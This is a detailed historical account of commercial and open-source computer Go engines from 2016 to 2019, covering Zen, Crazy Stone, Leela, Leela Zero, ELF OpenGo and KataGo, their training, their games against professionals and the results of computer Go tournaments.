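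Morawiecki (2017) reported in *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting*, a thread on the Computer-go mailing list, that late in its loss to Mi, Zen estimated its chance of winning at 84% when it was clearly two or three points behind. Kato replied that the value network had learned from games under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5. He had put off the correction, which was not easy, because he expected the problem to matter very rarely.

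Chinese rules count a player's stones and surrounded points, while Japanese rules count surrounded points and captured stones. The two methods usually give results within a point of each other, so komi matters more than the counting method. If Black leads by seven points before komi, as in Golaxy's pairs game, Black wins with a komi of 6.5 and loses with 7.5. Mi had Black, so Zen was playing White, whose chances its network overestimated in this kind of game.

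Such finishes should be rare, but they become more common when a program gives up points for safety while ahead, because it then tends to win narrowly. Ingo Althöfer, another member of the list, had once run experiments in which two Monte Carlo players used different values of komi. The games ended "rather often" with a score that both players counted as a win.

If Morawiecki's estimate was right, though, the network had probably also misjudged the position, because a one-point komi error can't turn a deficit of two or three points into a lead.

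For the game with Park, Kato set the komi to 5.5 to offset the network's 7.5, and he thought this worked. Zen lost anyway after a series of strange endgame moves. Its evaluation first treated three black stones as dead, although White couldn't capture them. Then the value network evaluated a group of white stones as alive in *seki*, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other without losing its own stones. The group's shape resembled seki, and the rollouts did not correct the mistake because Black needed many moves to capture the group.

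Kato later gave Zen the same position with two minutes to think, and it always chose a normal move. In the real game, its search tree had been much larger. Kato tentatively suggested that the deeper search had found a line leading to the false seki, which looked like a certain win, so Zen played toward it. More computation can make a program play worse in such a position, because the search concentrates on moves that the evaluation overrates.

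Pascutto joined the same discussion and explained why nobody had trained another network. Training meant leaving someone else's program running in the background for two to four weeks, which he called the "easiest thing ever in computer go". The hard part was getting games for each value of komi. Golaxy's developers later avoided the problem by using a network that estimated the score.

DeepZenGo kept improving. Three days after beating Iyama it beat Ichiriki Ryo in an even game. In June it won one game and lost one against professionals at the Mlily Cup, an international tournament, and in July it won two even games against Chou Chun-hsun, who had beaten it in a two-stone handicap game eleven months before. By October 2017 a forum member, who had mentioned Japanese professionals as its opponents, put its record on the Korean server WBaduk at 1,300 wins and 50 losses (*Tenchou no Igo 7 Zen*,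 2017). A 96% win rate would make Zen superhuman if the opponents were among the best professionals, but the count is unofficial and doesn't show how strong they were.

### Crazy Stone

Coulom had a version of Crazy Stone with a policy network ready for sale by May 2016. While he was testing its weaker levels on KGS, one of them reached 7 dan, which surprised him, and he thought the program might reach 8 dan on a powerful server (*Crazystone* (2016)). Professionals were still stronger, and on 5 June the program lost an even game on KGS to Hajin Lee, a Korean 3 dan professional.

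Coulom then took until early 2018 to produce a program built around a much deeper network. In *Crazy Stone is back* (2018), another thread on the Computer-go list, he described a 20-layer network that evaluated 3,200 positions per move, and he planned to follow it with a 40-layer network, "like Master". The program no longer used rollouts, the random games that had given Crazy Stone its strength since 2006.

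Coulom had also tried to build some Go knowledge into the network. Each layer uses information only from a point and its neighbors, so information about one end of a long chain of stones needs many layers to reach the other end. This matters in capturing races, where every empty point next to the chain counts. He tried passing the information along the chain directly, but this made the network much slower. He concluded that "adding more layers is simple and works."

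Coulom was still training networks for Crazy Stone in May 2020, when he announced one for the 9x9 board in *Crazy Stone is playing on CGOS 9x9* (Coulom, 2020). Unbalance sells a Windows edition of the program with "Zero" in its name. Crazy Stone's later strength came more from a new design than from the old code.

### Leela

Pascutto left the most detailed record of the three. According to the changelog on his *Leela* page, the full version became free on 7 April 2016, before it had any neural network. Version 0.6.2, released on 4 June, added a policy network trained on more than 32 million positions from strong players' games. Pascutto estimated that this made Leela about six stones stronger.

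Leela added a value network in version 0.9.0, released on 18 February 2017, and this was the release that got the attention of the Go press. Pascutto described the network as a "second opinion" to the Monte Carlo rollouts. Leela combined the two to estimate the winning chances and showed them side by side in its analysis window. The value network and a better search together made Leela another one or two stones stronger.

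Much of the old Leela program survived. Its networks worked only on the 19 by 19 board, so on smaller boards it still relied on a database of patterns and hand-chosen features of moves. Pascutto kept improving how the rollouts handled capturing races and seki, and the last version had a "much stronger" rollout method that he had trained by reinforcement learning. He also added a library of openings from professional games.

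Leela's value network, unlike AlphaGo's, learned from games between people. As a result, when Black received handicap stones, Leela rated White as more likely to win, because in its training games the player who gave the stones was stronger and usually won. Pascutto advised users to look at the rollouts' estimate in such games. The policy network's training data had also left blind spots, and he removed many of them in May 2017 by adding games by weaker players.

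### What customers could buy

The table lists the main releases with neural networks. Zen's publisher, Mynavi, gives the dates and prices of the English download editions in *『Zenith Go 6』 Special Contents* (2016) and on its page for Zenith Go 7. Crazy Stone's price comes from a forum user, and Leela's entries come from Pascutto.

| Release | Date | Price | Stated strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone Deep Learning | May 2016 | About $80 | 7 dan on KGS in Coulom's tests |
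| Leela 0.6.2 | 4 June 2016 | Free | Six stones above the previous version |
| Zenith Go 6 | 26 October 2016 | 10,240 yen plus tax | 7 dan; 95% wins against the previous version |
| Leela 0.9.0 | 18 February 2017 | Free | One to two stones above the previous version |
| Leela 0.11.0 | 24 October 2017 | Free | Over 9 dan, depending on hardware |
| Zenith Go 7 | 10 November 2017 | 11,264 yen | 9 dan |

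The table includes Zenith Go 6 because Mynavi advertised its engine as the version that won the March 2016 UEC Cup, and that version already used a network to choose moves. Unbalance also sold a phone version of Crazy Stone for $16.99 and rated it 5 dan on KGS. A free edition went up to 2 dan.

The dan ranks are amateur ranks from a server, so "9 dan" does not mean the strength of a 9 dan professional. A program's rank also depends on the buyer's computer. Kato estimated in March 2017 that the championship version of Zen would be about one stone weaker on a gaming PC and two or three stones weaker on a laptop. In 2017 a test account running the engine expected in Zenith Go 7, on hardware like an ordinary user's, reached 8 dan on KGS.

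### Did the head start help?

Zen's head start over Fine Art helped for about half a year. At the beginning of March 2016, Fine Art was a 5 kyu program and Zen was about three stones from a 9 dan professional. On 23 August, Fine Art beat a professional for the first time, and Zen lost to Chou with a two-stone handicap. Those results exaggerate the difference, because Fine Art won an online game while Zen lost an exhibition against a 9 dan. But in November Fine Art was beating Park Junghwan while Zen took one game of three from Cho, and by March 2017 Fine Art was beating champions most of the time. Zen's losses that month came in games with three hours per player, which suits people better, so the gap may have been smaller than it looked from the scores.

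NHN was a much bigger company than any behind the older programs, except perhaps Dwango, but it released its first version of Handol nine months after DeepZenGo beat Iyama. Its later start probably mattered more than its larger budget.

Zen is weak evidence of what a small team could do, because Dwango paid for its hardware. Its value network arrived about five months after the partnership began, whereas Leela, a free program, got one more than a year after DeepMind's paper. That fits Pascutto's remark that data was the bottleneck. An existing engine provided search and rollouts, which a newcomer could build in months, but not the millions of good games needed for training. So the older programs became useful products with neural networks sooner than Tencent's program did, but took longer to beat the best professionals.

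### Why they lost ground

Ojima and Pascutto were writing for home computers, which limited what they could use. Zenith Go 7 could not use a graphics card at all. In October 2017, a forum member who had corresponded with Ojima reported that this was because most customers were elderly people in Japan who didn't know what a GPU was, and because the new version was already about two stones stronger than the last, which was enough for a new product. Ojima accepted that free programs on expensive graphics cards might be stronger.

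Zen played worse without a GPU in tests on CGOS, a server where Go programs play one another. A version with ten processor cores and no GPU won 31 of 110 games against the same version with one core and one GPU, a deficit of about 160 Elo points. Even so, one user found that Zenith Go 7 won three of four games against Leela 0.11.0 running on a GPU.

Price was a harder problem. One customer who had bought the latest versions of Zen and Crazy Stone wrote in the same forum that he wouldn't upgrade, because Leela and another free engine were good enough for him. Others still planned to pay for Zen's better judgement of which groups were alive.

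The older programs' design was also going out of date. Zen and Leela had combined networks with rollouts, and Leela's networks had learned from human games, but AlphaGo Zero needed neither. Crazy Stone gave up rollouts within months of DeepMind's October 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero. DeepZenGo lost a tournament final to Fine Art that December. Leela 0.11.0, released six days after the paper, was the last version of the original program, as Pascutto soon began Leela Zero, an open project to rebuild AlphaGo Zero.

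## How did open projects rebuild AlphaGo Zero?

Pascutto published Leela Zero's code on 25 October 2017, a week after DeepMind's paper. Facebook, Tencent, an Italian academic project, an engineer at a trading firm and a group of enthusiasts with some help from Google later published their own versions. All used the method in DeepMind's papers, but their hardware ranged from volunteers' home PCs to 2,000 data-center GPUs.

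### Open programs before Leela Zero

Facebook's Darkforest was still an amateur-level program in early 2016. Facebook's later engine kept Darkforest's code for applying the rules and scoring finished games (Tian, Ma and colleagues, *ELF OpenGo*, 2019). Brian Lee's MuGo reimplemented the first AlphaGo paper in Python. Japan had Ray and Rn, a version of Ray with a neural network.

AQ, by Yu Yamaguchi, has the clearest record against professionals. Yamaguchi released it in late 2017, but it had already reached the semi-finals of the UEC Cup, presumably the one in March 2017, seven months before the AlphaGo Zero paper. In December it finished fourth at the Japanese tournament where Tianrang came third. These results come from a description of AQ that trohde (2018) copied to the Life in 19x19 forum in *Hajin Lee (Haylee) 4p vs. AQ, Sat. 2018-03-03 23:00 UTC, OGS*. The description's writer, who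 was about to run AQ in a public game, also claimed that it beat Leela 0.11 in 87% of their games.

That game was against Hajin Lee, the Korean professional who had beaten Crazy Stone in 2016. AQ won on 3 March 2018, using a single GTX 970 graphics card in a computer that cost about $1,200. AQ had beaten two other professionals online that same week and was said to have a 95–5 record against Japanese professionals on stronger hardware, so one forum member was probably wrong to call this the first even-game win over a professional by a free open-source program.

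The 95–5 record would put AQ about 500 Elo points above its average opponent, but nobody in the thread gave those opponents' names or the time limits. The win over Lee is weak evidence by itself. A forum member put AQ at about 3,200 or more on the weaker computer and Lee at 2,966, which would make AQ a 79% favorite. Together, the results suggest AQ had reached professional strength by early 2018.

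### How volunteers trained Leela Zero

Tanksley and Wunsch (2019) argue in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* that attempts to copy the first AlphaGo "really went nowhere" because few people could get enough games by strong players. This is wrong about Fine Art and CGI, but a lack of data had held Pascutto back. AlphaGo Zero's method needed no human games, so he no longer lacked data, but he did lack computing power.

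In the introduction to the Leela Zero code, Pascutto estimated that recomputing AlphaGo Zero's weights would take about 1,700 years on commodity hardware. He said that anyone who already had those weights and a few of Google's TPUs could run his program at about AlphaGo Zero's strength. He had neither, so he asked the public for help.

Volunteers installed a client program that downloaded the current best network, played games against itself, and sent the game records to a central server. Once enough new games had arrived, the project trained a new network on them. According to *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go*, the new network then played a match against the current best one and replaced it only if it won convincingly. The clients switched to the winner, and the cycle started again. Tanksley and Wunsch describe the same arrangement at Leela Chess Zero, which grew out of Leela Zero's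 code and where a round took several tens of thousands of games.

Self-play is easy to split among volunteers because their computers can play separate games without communicating with one another, and a slow computer just contributes fewer games. Training the network is harder to split up but takes much less hardware. Facebook later ran the same kind of loop with 2,000 GPUs playing games and only eight training on them.

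Volunteers began contributing on 10 November 2017, the day Leela Zero's first network came out. Network size is usually given as the number of blocks (groups of layers) and channels (the values a layer keeps for each point on the board). The first network had one layer and eight channels. By 25 April 2018 the best network had 15 blocks and 192 channels, and the last one, from February 2021, had 40 blocks and 256 channels, or 47 million weights. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (Cazenave, 2020) explains that most projects start with small networks because they are faster and so produce more games in the same time.

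Four months after the start, about 500 people were connecting every day and the number online had never fallen below 200, according to Shine's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul*. At that scale, 1,700 years of work would take 3.4 years on 500 computers or 8.5 years on 200.

Pascutto estimated that his project was several hundred times slower than AlphaZero's training run, which used 5,000 chips that he considered equivalent to 20,000 high-end graphics cards. If 200 to 500 volunteers had each run one such card all day, the project would have been only 40 to 100 times slower. His estimate implies that the typical volunteer contributed much less than that.

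### When Leela Zero reached professional and superhuman strength

Leela Zero's first documented wins against professionals date from about March 2018. A Chinese headline in early February still described it as close to professional strength. By the time Shine wrote about it, the program had beaten several Chinese professionals, including national champions, on the Go platform Yike Weiqi. The article gives no scores and reports that the program made some very amateurish mistakes in these games. Pascutto thought such mistakes were more noticeable in a program that nobody had patched with human knowledge.

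The clearest result came on 15 March 2018, when Leela Zero beat Hajin Lee, who had lost to AQ twelve days earlier. In *Hajin Lee (Haylee) vs. Leela Zero, March 15, 21:00 UTC, OGS*, Bonobo posted her announcement that Leela Zero would run on four GTX 1080 graphics cards. It played Black and took only about ten seconds a move. The official margin was 2.5 points, but one forum member counted 7.5 and thought the software had scored a seki wrongly. Another calculated that a single mid-range card would need about 100 seconds a move to match that.

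One game against a 4 dan professional who had probably retired shows professional strength at most. It is harder to date when Leela Zero became superhuman, because there is no record of it playing a series of even games against top professionals. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the first paper on the KataGo engine, David Wu (2019) judged Leela Zero's network number 130 to be "a likely professional or possibly just-superhuman level" on strong consumer hardware. That network had 15 blocks, like the one from April 2018.

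Tian and colleagues called Leela Zero superhuman in February 2019, but they cited no games against people. Comparisons between engines give firmer evidence. In June 2019, KataGo's developers found that their new network was slightly stronger than Facebook's network and about as strong as Leela Zero's network number 200. Facebook's engine had already beaten top professionals 20–0 with an earlier, weaker network. Leela Zero was therefore almost certainly superhuman by mid-2019, and possibly a year earlier.

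### Facebook's ELF OpenGo

On 2 May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, an engine built on ELF, its existing software for AI research on games. Tian and Zitnick (2018) wrote in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* that the work had begun "earlier this year", so it took at most about four months. A timeline in Facebook AI Research slides shows that the "model takes off" between January and April. Facebook released both the code and the trained network under the permissive BSD licence, which allows their use even in closed commercial products.

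ELF OpenGo had already won all 14 of its games against four South Korean professionals. Facebook then extended the series to 20 games, five for each player, and the engine won them all. According to Tian and colleagues, the players' world rankings at the time were third for Kim Ji-seok, fifth for Shin Jin-seo, 23rd for Park Yeonghun and 30th for Choi Cheolhan.

These games were a demanding test because the conditions favored the humans. ELF OpenGo ran on one Nvidia V100, a data-center GPU, had 50 seconds a move, and could not search during its opponent's turn. The professionals had unlimited time. Games typically lasted three or four hours, and one took more than six. Facebook paid the professionals to play and offered a significant bonus for winning.

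ELF OpenGo won twenty games in a row, so its chance of winning each game was probably at least 86%. A program with exactly that chance would do that only about one time in twenty. This is the best direct evidence of superhuman play for any of the open engines, and it is better than most of what the commercial teams published. It does not quite establish the near-unbeaten level that Master showed over 60 games.

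The program still had weaknesses. In some games its estimate of its chances of winning suddenly dropped, for example when it misjudged a *ladder*, a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board and that human players learn as beginners. The professionals gained an advantage from these mistakes but could not keep it.

Facebook also tested the engine against Leela Zero's network of 25 April 2018. Its announcement first gave the score as 200–0. A day later, Tian and Zitnick corrected it to 198–2 because a flaw in their setup had given Leela Zero less thinking time than intended. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* repeats the original score. The later paper reports a longer match, which ELF OpenGo won 980–18, a lead of about 700 Elo points.

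Facebook changed the code while training the network that beat the professionals, so not even Facebook could repeat the run. Tian and colleagues therefore trained a new network from scratch, with 2,000 GPUs playing games for 16 days. They judged it superhuman after nine days. Its best version was about 150 Elo points stronger than the first network, although strength rose and fell considerably from version to version.

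Facebook published the new network on 15 February 2019. According to Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019), the release also included all 20 million self-play games, 1,500 intermediate networks and a version of the engine that ran on Windows.

### Volunteers or 2,000 GPUs

Facebook AI gave the length of the first run as two weeks, and later, on its *ELF OpenGo* page, as 15 days. Two weeks on 2,000 GPUs comes to 28,000 GPU-days.

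Leela Zero's volunteers had contributed at least as many machine-days by then, more than 33,000 if the number online never fell below 200 between 10 November 2017 and 25 April 2018. Yet their network lost 98% of its games to Facebook's, probably mainly because a home computer did far less work in a day than a V100. The volunteers had also spent part of their time on a series of small networks, and their best network was still smaller than Facebook's.

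Facebook's second run produced about 20 million games in 16 days. Leela Zero needed more than two years to play a similar number against itself, reaching about 21 million by 2020. This estimate is based on Cazenave's use of the last two million of those games, starting with number 19 million.

Facebook also had the money to hire four leading professionals for 20 long games, whereas the evidence for Leela Zero's strength comes from online games and comparisons with other engines. This may make the gap between the projects look larger than it was in early 2018, since few people had tested Leela Zero against the very best players.

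One advantage of the volunteer project was that the public could follow its training and download its networks throughout, while Facebook released its engine only once it was finished. Pascutto saw availability as the point of the work. He told Shine that DeepMind's program had beaten the best humans but had left Go players with only a few games to study. In the abstract for his talk *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, he wrote that Leela Zero had made both the software and the networks available to anyone, and that the next task was to make them useful to players.

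Leela Zero also kept improving, and Cazenave wrote in 2020 that its latest versions were stronger than ELF OpenGo. Facebook's work helped the project, since users could run Facebook's network with Leela Zero's search. The last release, version 0.17, came out on 4 April 2019, and the training server ran until 15 February 2021. The project's website then directed visitors to two other engines, KataGo and SAI.

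Tanksley and Wunsch see a scientific benefit in rebuilding a system without the original code. If DeepMind had shared its code, a successful rerun would have shown only that the same program gave the same result. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo showed that the published method worked when other people wrote the program. The argument holds for the method, but neither project could check DeepMind's exact figures.

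### Minigo, PhoenixGo and SAI

Go enthusiasts built Minigo to replicate the AlphaGo Zero paper. They started from MuGo and added the paper's network design and other features. The introduction to the Minigo code stresses that it was not a DeepMind project, although Google, DeepMind's parent company, had "generously made available" some of the resources. Wu credits Minigo with working out basic technical details of the training process that DeepMind's papers left unclear.

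Tencent released PhoenixGo in 2018, the year PhoenixGo beat Fine Art. Plaat lists it among the open reimplementations that came with a trained network. Tencent had previously kept the code for its own engine Fine Art private.

Tian and colleagues put Minigo, PhoenixGo and AQ at about Leela Zero's level. They reported no matches to support this, so it is best read as an informed opinion. They also list AQ among the projects that rebuilt AlphaGo Zero, which is odd because AQ was playing in tournaments before the AlphaGo Zero paper came out.

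SAI was an academic experiment by a group that publishes as CuriosAI. The group modified Leela Zero 0.17 because it wanted an engine that could handle different values of komi, which Leela Zero could not. Chieti-Pescara University in Italy provided the resources for SAI's training server. The group describes its 9 by 9 networks as superhuman, but this is little evidence of strength on the full board, where its first networks were weak.

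The SAI project could reuse Leela Zero's code because Pascutto had published it under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms.

### KataGo

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, started KataGo. It came out on 27 February 2019, twelve days after Facebook's second release. The code is under the permissive MIT licence, and Wu also published the networks and training games from his main run.

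| | Leela Zero | ELF OpenGo | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 25 October 2017 | 2 May 2018 | 27 February 2019 |
| Licence | GPL | BSD | MIT |
| Who provided the computing | Volunteers | Facebook | Jane Street, later volunteers |
| Hardware for the first results | 200 or more computers at a time, for months | 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks | Up to 35 GPUs for a week |
| Evidence of strength at release | None, as there was no trained network | 14–0 against top professionals | Comparisons with Leela Zero |

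Wu wrote that a week of training on about 30 GPUs had brought the first version of KataGo to "a likely strong pro or perhaps just-super-human level" of play. He warned that he did not yet know whether his changes to the training method would still help in a longer run. KataGo had not played a match against leading professionals, so his estimate depended entirely on how strong Leela Zero was.

The second run showed that KataGo was superhuman. It lasted 19 days in May and June 2019 and passed the first run after about three and a half days. By the end it had matched ELF OpenGo's strength with about a fiftieth of the computation, Jane Street estimated. The GPU counts are roughly consistent with that estimate, since KataGo used 28 GPUs for 19 days, or 532 GPU-days, while Facebook's second run took 32,000.

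KataGo's record of its training gives the figures for all the runs before volunteers took over.

| Run | Dates | Hardware | Strength at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | February 2019, 7 days | Up to 35 V100 GPUs | Close to Leela Zero's network 130 |
| Second | May–June 2019, 19 days | Up to 28 V100 GPUs | Slightly above ELF OpenGo's second network |
| Third | December 2019 to June 2020, 157 days of training | 28 GPUs at first, 46 for most of the run | About 1,000 Elo points above the second run |

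The last figure is the difference between the best networks of the second and third runs, which were rated 908 and 1,919 in a large set of test games. Each network searched the same number of positions per move, so the test did not account for larger networks being slower. Most of the games were between KataGo's own networks, and the developers caution that the ratings may not carry over exactly to other engines. They guessed that one of Leela Zero's strongest networks would be rated between 1,250 and 1,450 on the same scale. If that is right, KataGo was 470 to 670 points ahead of it by June 2020, enough to win at least 93% of games between them.

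Even the third run used fewer than 7,300 GPU-days, less than a quarter of what Facebook's second run used. That was still far more than most hobbyists could afford, and the developers thank Jane Street for supporting some of the runs and experiments.

Since 28 November 2020, volunteers' computers have played KataGo's training games, along with rating games that measure the strength of new networks. Leela Zero's server shut down eleven weeks after the change. KataGo's volunteer run continued from the peak of its third run instead of starting from random play. The project had already reached superhuman strength on a sponsor's GPUs before it asked the public for help, whereas Leela Zero asked for help first.

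In April 2024, KataGo's statistics showed that 1,092 people had contributed since the run began, but only 43 in the previous week, far fewer than the 500 or so who connected to Leela Zero each day in early 2018. Even so, KataGo added about 16 million training games a year over the next two years, close to its average for the first three and a half. Its total rose from 59.7 million games to more than 92 million, and its total number of contributors reached 1,376.

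In 2022 researchers built a program that beat KataGo by exploiting its weaknesses, although human amateurs could beat that program. Training KataGo against such attacks has only partly helped. An engine can evidently win nearly all its ordinary games against people and still lose badly in positions that rarely arise in its self-play.

The project is still active. Its developers released version 1.18.1 on 24 August 2026, almost nine years after Pascutto asked for volunteers.

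## What do the computer Go tournaments of 2016 to 2019 show?

Much of the evidence for these engines' strength comes from their makers, and some of the engines, such as Leela Zero and KataGo, hardly ever played top professionals. Tournaments between programs provide a partial check, because rival teams' engines played each other in public and Go forum members recorded the results as they came in.

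The table lists the ten main events. The dates and fields up to the end of 2017 come from computer-go.info. Power's (2019) column in the American Go E-Journal, *The Power Report*, covers the 2019 World AI Go Open and names the 2018 winner. Dashes mark missing figures, and the last column shows which of the top two had public code.

| Event | Entrants | Winner | Runner-up | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
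| UEC Cup, Tokyo, March 2016 | 32 | Zen (Japan, small commercial team) | Darkforest (US, Facebook) | Darkforest |
| UEC Cup, Tokyo, March 2017 | 30 | Fine Art (China, internet company) | DeepZenGo (Japan, Zen's team with a corporate backer) | Neither |
| World AI Go Open, Ordos, August 2017 | 12 | DeepZenGo | CGI (Taiwan, university) | Neither |
| AI Ryusei, Tokyo, December 2017 | 17 or 18 | Fine Art | DeepZenGo | Neither |
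| Fuzhou tournament, April 2018 | 8 | PhoenixGo (China, internet company) | Fine Art | PhoenixGo, in part |
| Tencent competition, June–July 2018 | 11 | Fine Art | Golaxy (China, start-up) | Neither |
| World AI Go Open, August 2018 | – | Golaxy | – | Not Golaxy |
| AI Ryusei, Tokyo, December 2018 | 14 | Golaxy | Hybrid of Rn and Leela Zero (Japan, independent) | The hybrid's parts |
| World AI Go Open, Rizhao, August 2019 | 14 | Fine Art | Golaxy | Neither |
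| UEC Cup, Tokyo, December 2019 | – | Golaxy | AQZ (Japan, company-backed) | Not Golaxy |

Entrant numbers are a little uncertain. For AI Ryusei 2017, the successor to the UEC Cup, computer-go.info gives 18 programs and Power gives 17, while the final ranking from the organiser, the Igo & Shogi Channel, has 15 places.

### Who came and who left

In March 2016 no Chinese program finished in the top two, and Fine Art was still playing at about 5 kyu. A year later Fine Art won the UEC Cup, winning all eleven of its games, two of them against DeepZenGo, according to Quartz. Chinese programs won all seven events from December 2017 on.

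The World AI Go Open is a fairer measure of the number of Chinese teams, because it was held in China both times and its entrants' countries are on record. In 2017, four of the 12 programs were Chinese and three were Japanese. In 2019, eight of 14 were Chinese and one was Japanese. Location clearly matters, since 11 of the 15 programs ranked at AI Ryusei in Tokyo in December 2017 were Japanese.

Open engines became serious contenders in 2018. At Ordos in August 2017, Brian Lee's open MuGo won one of its five games, against the weakest program there. At Fuzhou eight months later, Leela Zero came third and TSGo, a Chinese entry built on the open engine AQ, came fourth. Two of the last four in the Tencent competition, AQ and Facebook's ELF OpenGo, were open. Leela Zero was fourth in 2019, behind Fine Art, Golaxy and the South Korean Handol. But Tencent's PhoenixGo was the only winner whose code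 became public. Companies that kept their engines private generally stayed ahead, though open engines still reached the semi-finals.

Zen's team finished first or second in all four events up to December 2017 but did not appear in later finals. An early list of entrants for Fuzhou had DeepZenGo, CGI and Tianrang as confirmed, but none of them played. Because Zen withdrew while it was still the second-best program in the field, the tournaments can't show how far it would have fallen behind. DolBaram, another older program, which had beaten Cho Chikun with a four-stone handicap in 2015, kept entering and did fall behind. The Korean program was last of the 15 ranked programs at AI Ryusei 2017 and ninth of 11 in the Tencent preliminaries.

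### Ordos, August 2017

Five preliminary rounds at the World AI Go Open in Ordos reduced the field from 12 programs to eight, which then played a single-game knockout. Uberdude posted the results on Life in 19x19 round by round.

CGI beat DeepZenGo in the second round. Uberdude, who was watching online, wasn't sure whether DeepZenGo had resigned or lost by half a point with a komi of 6.5. CGI beat Fine Art in the fourth round, and Fine Art beat DeepZenGo in the fifth. CGI advanced to the knockout with five wins, Fine Art with four and DeepZenGo with three. DeepZenGo then beat Fine Art in the semi-final and CGI in the final.

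DeepZenGo took the title despite losing two games, and CGI came second after winning seven of its eight. In the five games that these two programs and Fine Art played against one another, CGI won two and lost one, DeepZenGo won two and lost two, and Fine Art won one and lost two. CGI would have been champion if the two stages had been played in the opposite order.

A single-game knockout is weak evidence of which program is strongest. Under the Elo formula, a program rated 100 points above its opponent wins 64% of the time, so its chance of winning both a semi-final and a final against such opponents is 0.64 × 0.64, or 41%. A program rated 100 points below both opponents would still win both games 13% of the time. To have a 90% chance, a program would need to be about 500 points better than each opponent.

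By the same arithmetic, the tournament is much more useful for ruling out large gaps in strength than for ranking the engines. If Fine Art had been 320 points stronger than both CGI and DeepZenGo, it would have lost two or more of its three games against them only about one time in twenty. Fine Art was probably already superhuman by then, judging by its games against Ke Jie and others, so CGI and DeepZenGo were probably not far below that level. By August 2017, a large Chinese company, a Taiwanese university laboratory and a small Japanese team had engines of roughly comparable strength.

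Luck also affected the bottom of the table. Leela, AQ, Abacus and the French program Golois each had two wins and were competing for the last two places. The tie-break was the total number of wins by each program's opponents, which was 12 for Leela and AQ, 11 for Golois and 9 for Abacus. AQ and Abacus each got one of their wins against Oracle, a Chinese entry that lost all its games and that Uberdude put below 20 kyu.

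### Who won at Fuzhou?

PhoenixGo won the World AI Go Tournament in Fuzhou on 27 and 28 April 2018, and Golaxy won the similarly named World AI Go Open that August. Tencent lists the Fuzhou title in its introduction to the PhoenixGo code. Tristan Cazenave's paper *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* also reports that PhoenixGo won, defeating Fine Art and Leela Zero. His program, Golois, lost all five of its preliminary games in Fuzhou.

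The fullest account is the forum thread *A good chance to see LZ vs FineArt*, started by Vargo (2018), though part of it seems at first to contradict the other accounts. Uberdude reported there that PhoenixGo had won the first two games of the final. Less than three hours later, another member posted the score between the two programs as 2–2.

Both reports can be right. Fine Art had beaten PhoenixGo in the second preliminary round, and the member who posted 2–2 explained that the final had three games, all played regardless of the score. He linked four game records. Judging by the numbers in their addresses, one game was probably from 27 April, the day of the preliminaries, and three were from 28 April. Fine Art must therefore have won the third game of the final, so PhoenixGo won the final 2–1 and the two programs finished 2–2 over the whole event.

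PhoenixGo's win in the three-game final does not show that it was the stronger program. An equally strong program wins such a final half the time, and one that is 100 points weaker still wins about 30% of the time. A match would have to last about 33 games to give a program with a 100-point advantage a 95% chance of winning. Both finalists came from Tencent, so their order matters little for counting how many groups had caught up.

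### Unequal hardware

Tencent's own competition had a longer format. After seven rounds on 23 and 24 June, Fine Art had won all seven games and Leela Zero six, and four programs had four wins each (Yamashita 2018, *Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition will be held in June*). The top eight then played each other twice on Tencent's Fox server, once with each colour, and the best four went on to longer matches. Fine Art beat AQ 3–0 in one semi-final, and Golaxy beat ELF OpenGo 3–2 in the other. Fine Art then beat Golaxy 7–0 in the final.

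The preliminary standings are less reliable than they look. They add up to 42 wins, but 11 programs can play only 35 games in seven rounds, so the other seven wins must have gone to whichever program had no opponent in each round. Three of the results were also circular, with ELF OpenGo beating Golaxy, Golaxy beating AQ, and AQ beating ELF OpenGo.

Leela Zero's win over ELF OpenGo in the fifth round is the strangest result. ELF OpenGo had won 198 of 200 games against Leela Zero in Facebook's match that spring (Facebook, 2018), a rate that would give Leela Zero about a 1% chance of winning a single game. For the tournament, however, Leela Zero's team had apparently entered an unofficial 40-block network, much bigger than the one Facebook had tested. Kyle Biedermann, a member of the mailing list, passed on a rumour that it ran on six GTX 1080 Ti cards while ELF OpenGo had a single GPU. Before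 the event, Uberdude wasn't sure whether the ELF entry would be Facebook's program or just Facebook's network running in Leela Zero's search. He expected the network with Leela Zero's search to be a fair bit weaker.

An engine's name on a tournament list therefore refers to a particular combination of network, search program and graphics cards, which may change by the next event. Even so, Leela Zero was probably superhuman on strong hardware by June 2018, because it could compete with ELF OpenGo, which had just beaten top professionals 20–0. Comparisons with KataGo made this nearly certain a year later. ELF OpenGo beat Leela Zero in July 2018, leaving the two level in the games Uberdude reported.

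The July stage had other problems. Members of the thread started by Bonobo (2018), *"Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition" June 23 + 24, 2017* (the title has the wrong year), learned that operators were copying moves onto the server by hand and that some had clicked on the wrong point. In its loss to ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero played one point to the left of the move it obviously needed. AQ's author said he had tripled his computing power against Leela Zero. AQ finished above Leela Zero and took a semi-final place, so Leela Zero, which had come second in June, missed the semi-finals. In another game, ELF OpenGo failed to recognise that its stones were dead, and a human referee had to end the game.

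The longer matches were more informative. A program with a 65% chance of winning each game would win seven in a row about one time in twenty, so Fine Art's 7–0 win suggests a lead over Golaxy of at least 110 rating points. Yet Golaxy had beaten it in the round-robin a few weeks earlier, in a very short game in which Fine Art seemed to misread a ladder. Fine Art beat Golaxy again at Rizhao in 2019, 4–1. A program would beat an equally strong opponent 4–1 or better about one time in five, so this score is weak evidence of the overwhelming strength that Power saw in it.

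### Komi, absent programs and hosts who also played

Tournaments in different countries used different rules, which can favor some engines over others. Leela Zero's network had learned only from games with 7.5 points of komi. The hybrid program that came second in Tokyo in December 2018 had added rollouts to this network to make up for the "wrong" komi, according to a Computer-go mailing list discussion that began with *AI Ryusei 2018 result* (Yamashita, 2018). Its developer said that rollouts seemed to be no help when the komi was right. Golaxy, the winner, did not have this problem, and its makers described in their entry form how they retrained it for particular komi values and board sizes. This preparation may have helped more in Tokyo than it would have in China, where 7.5 is usual.

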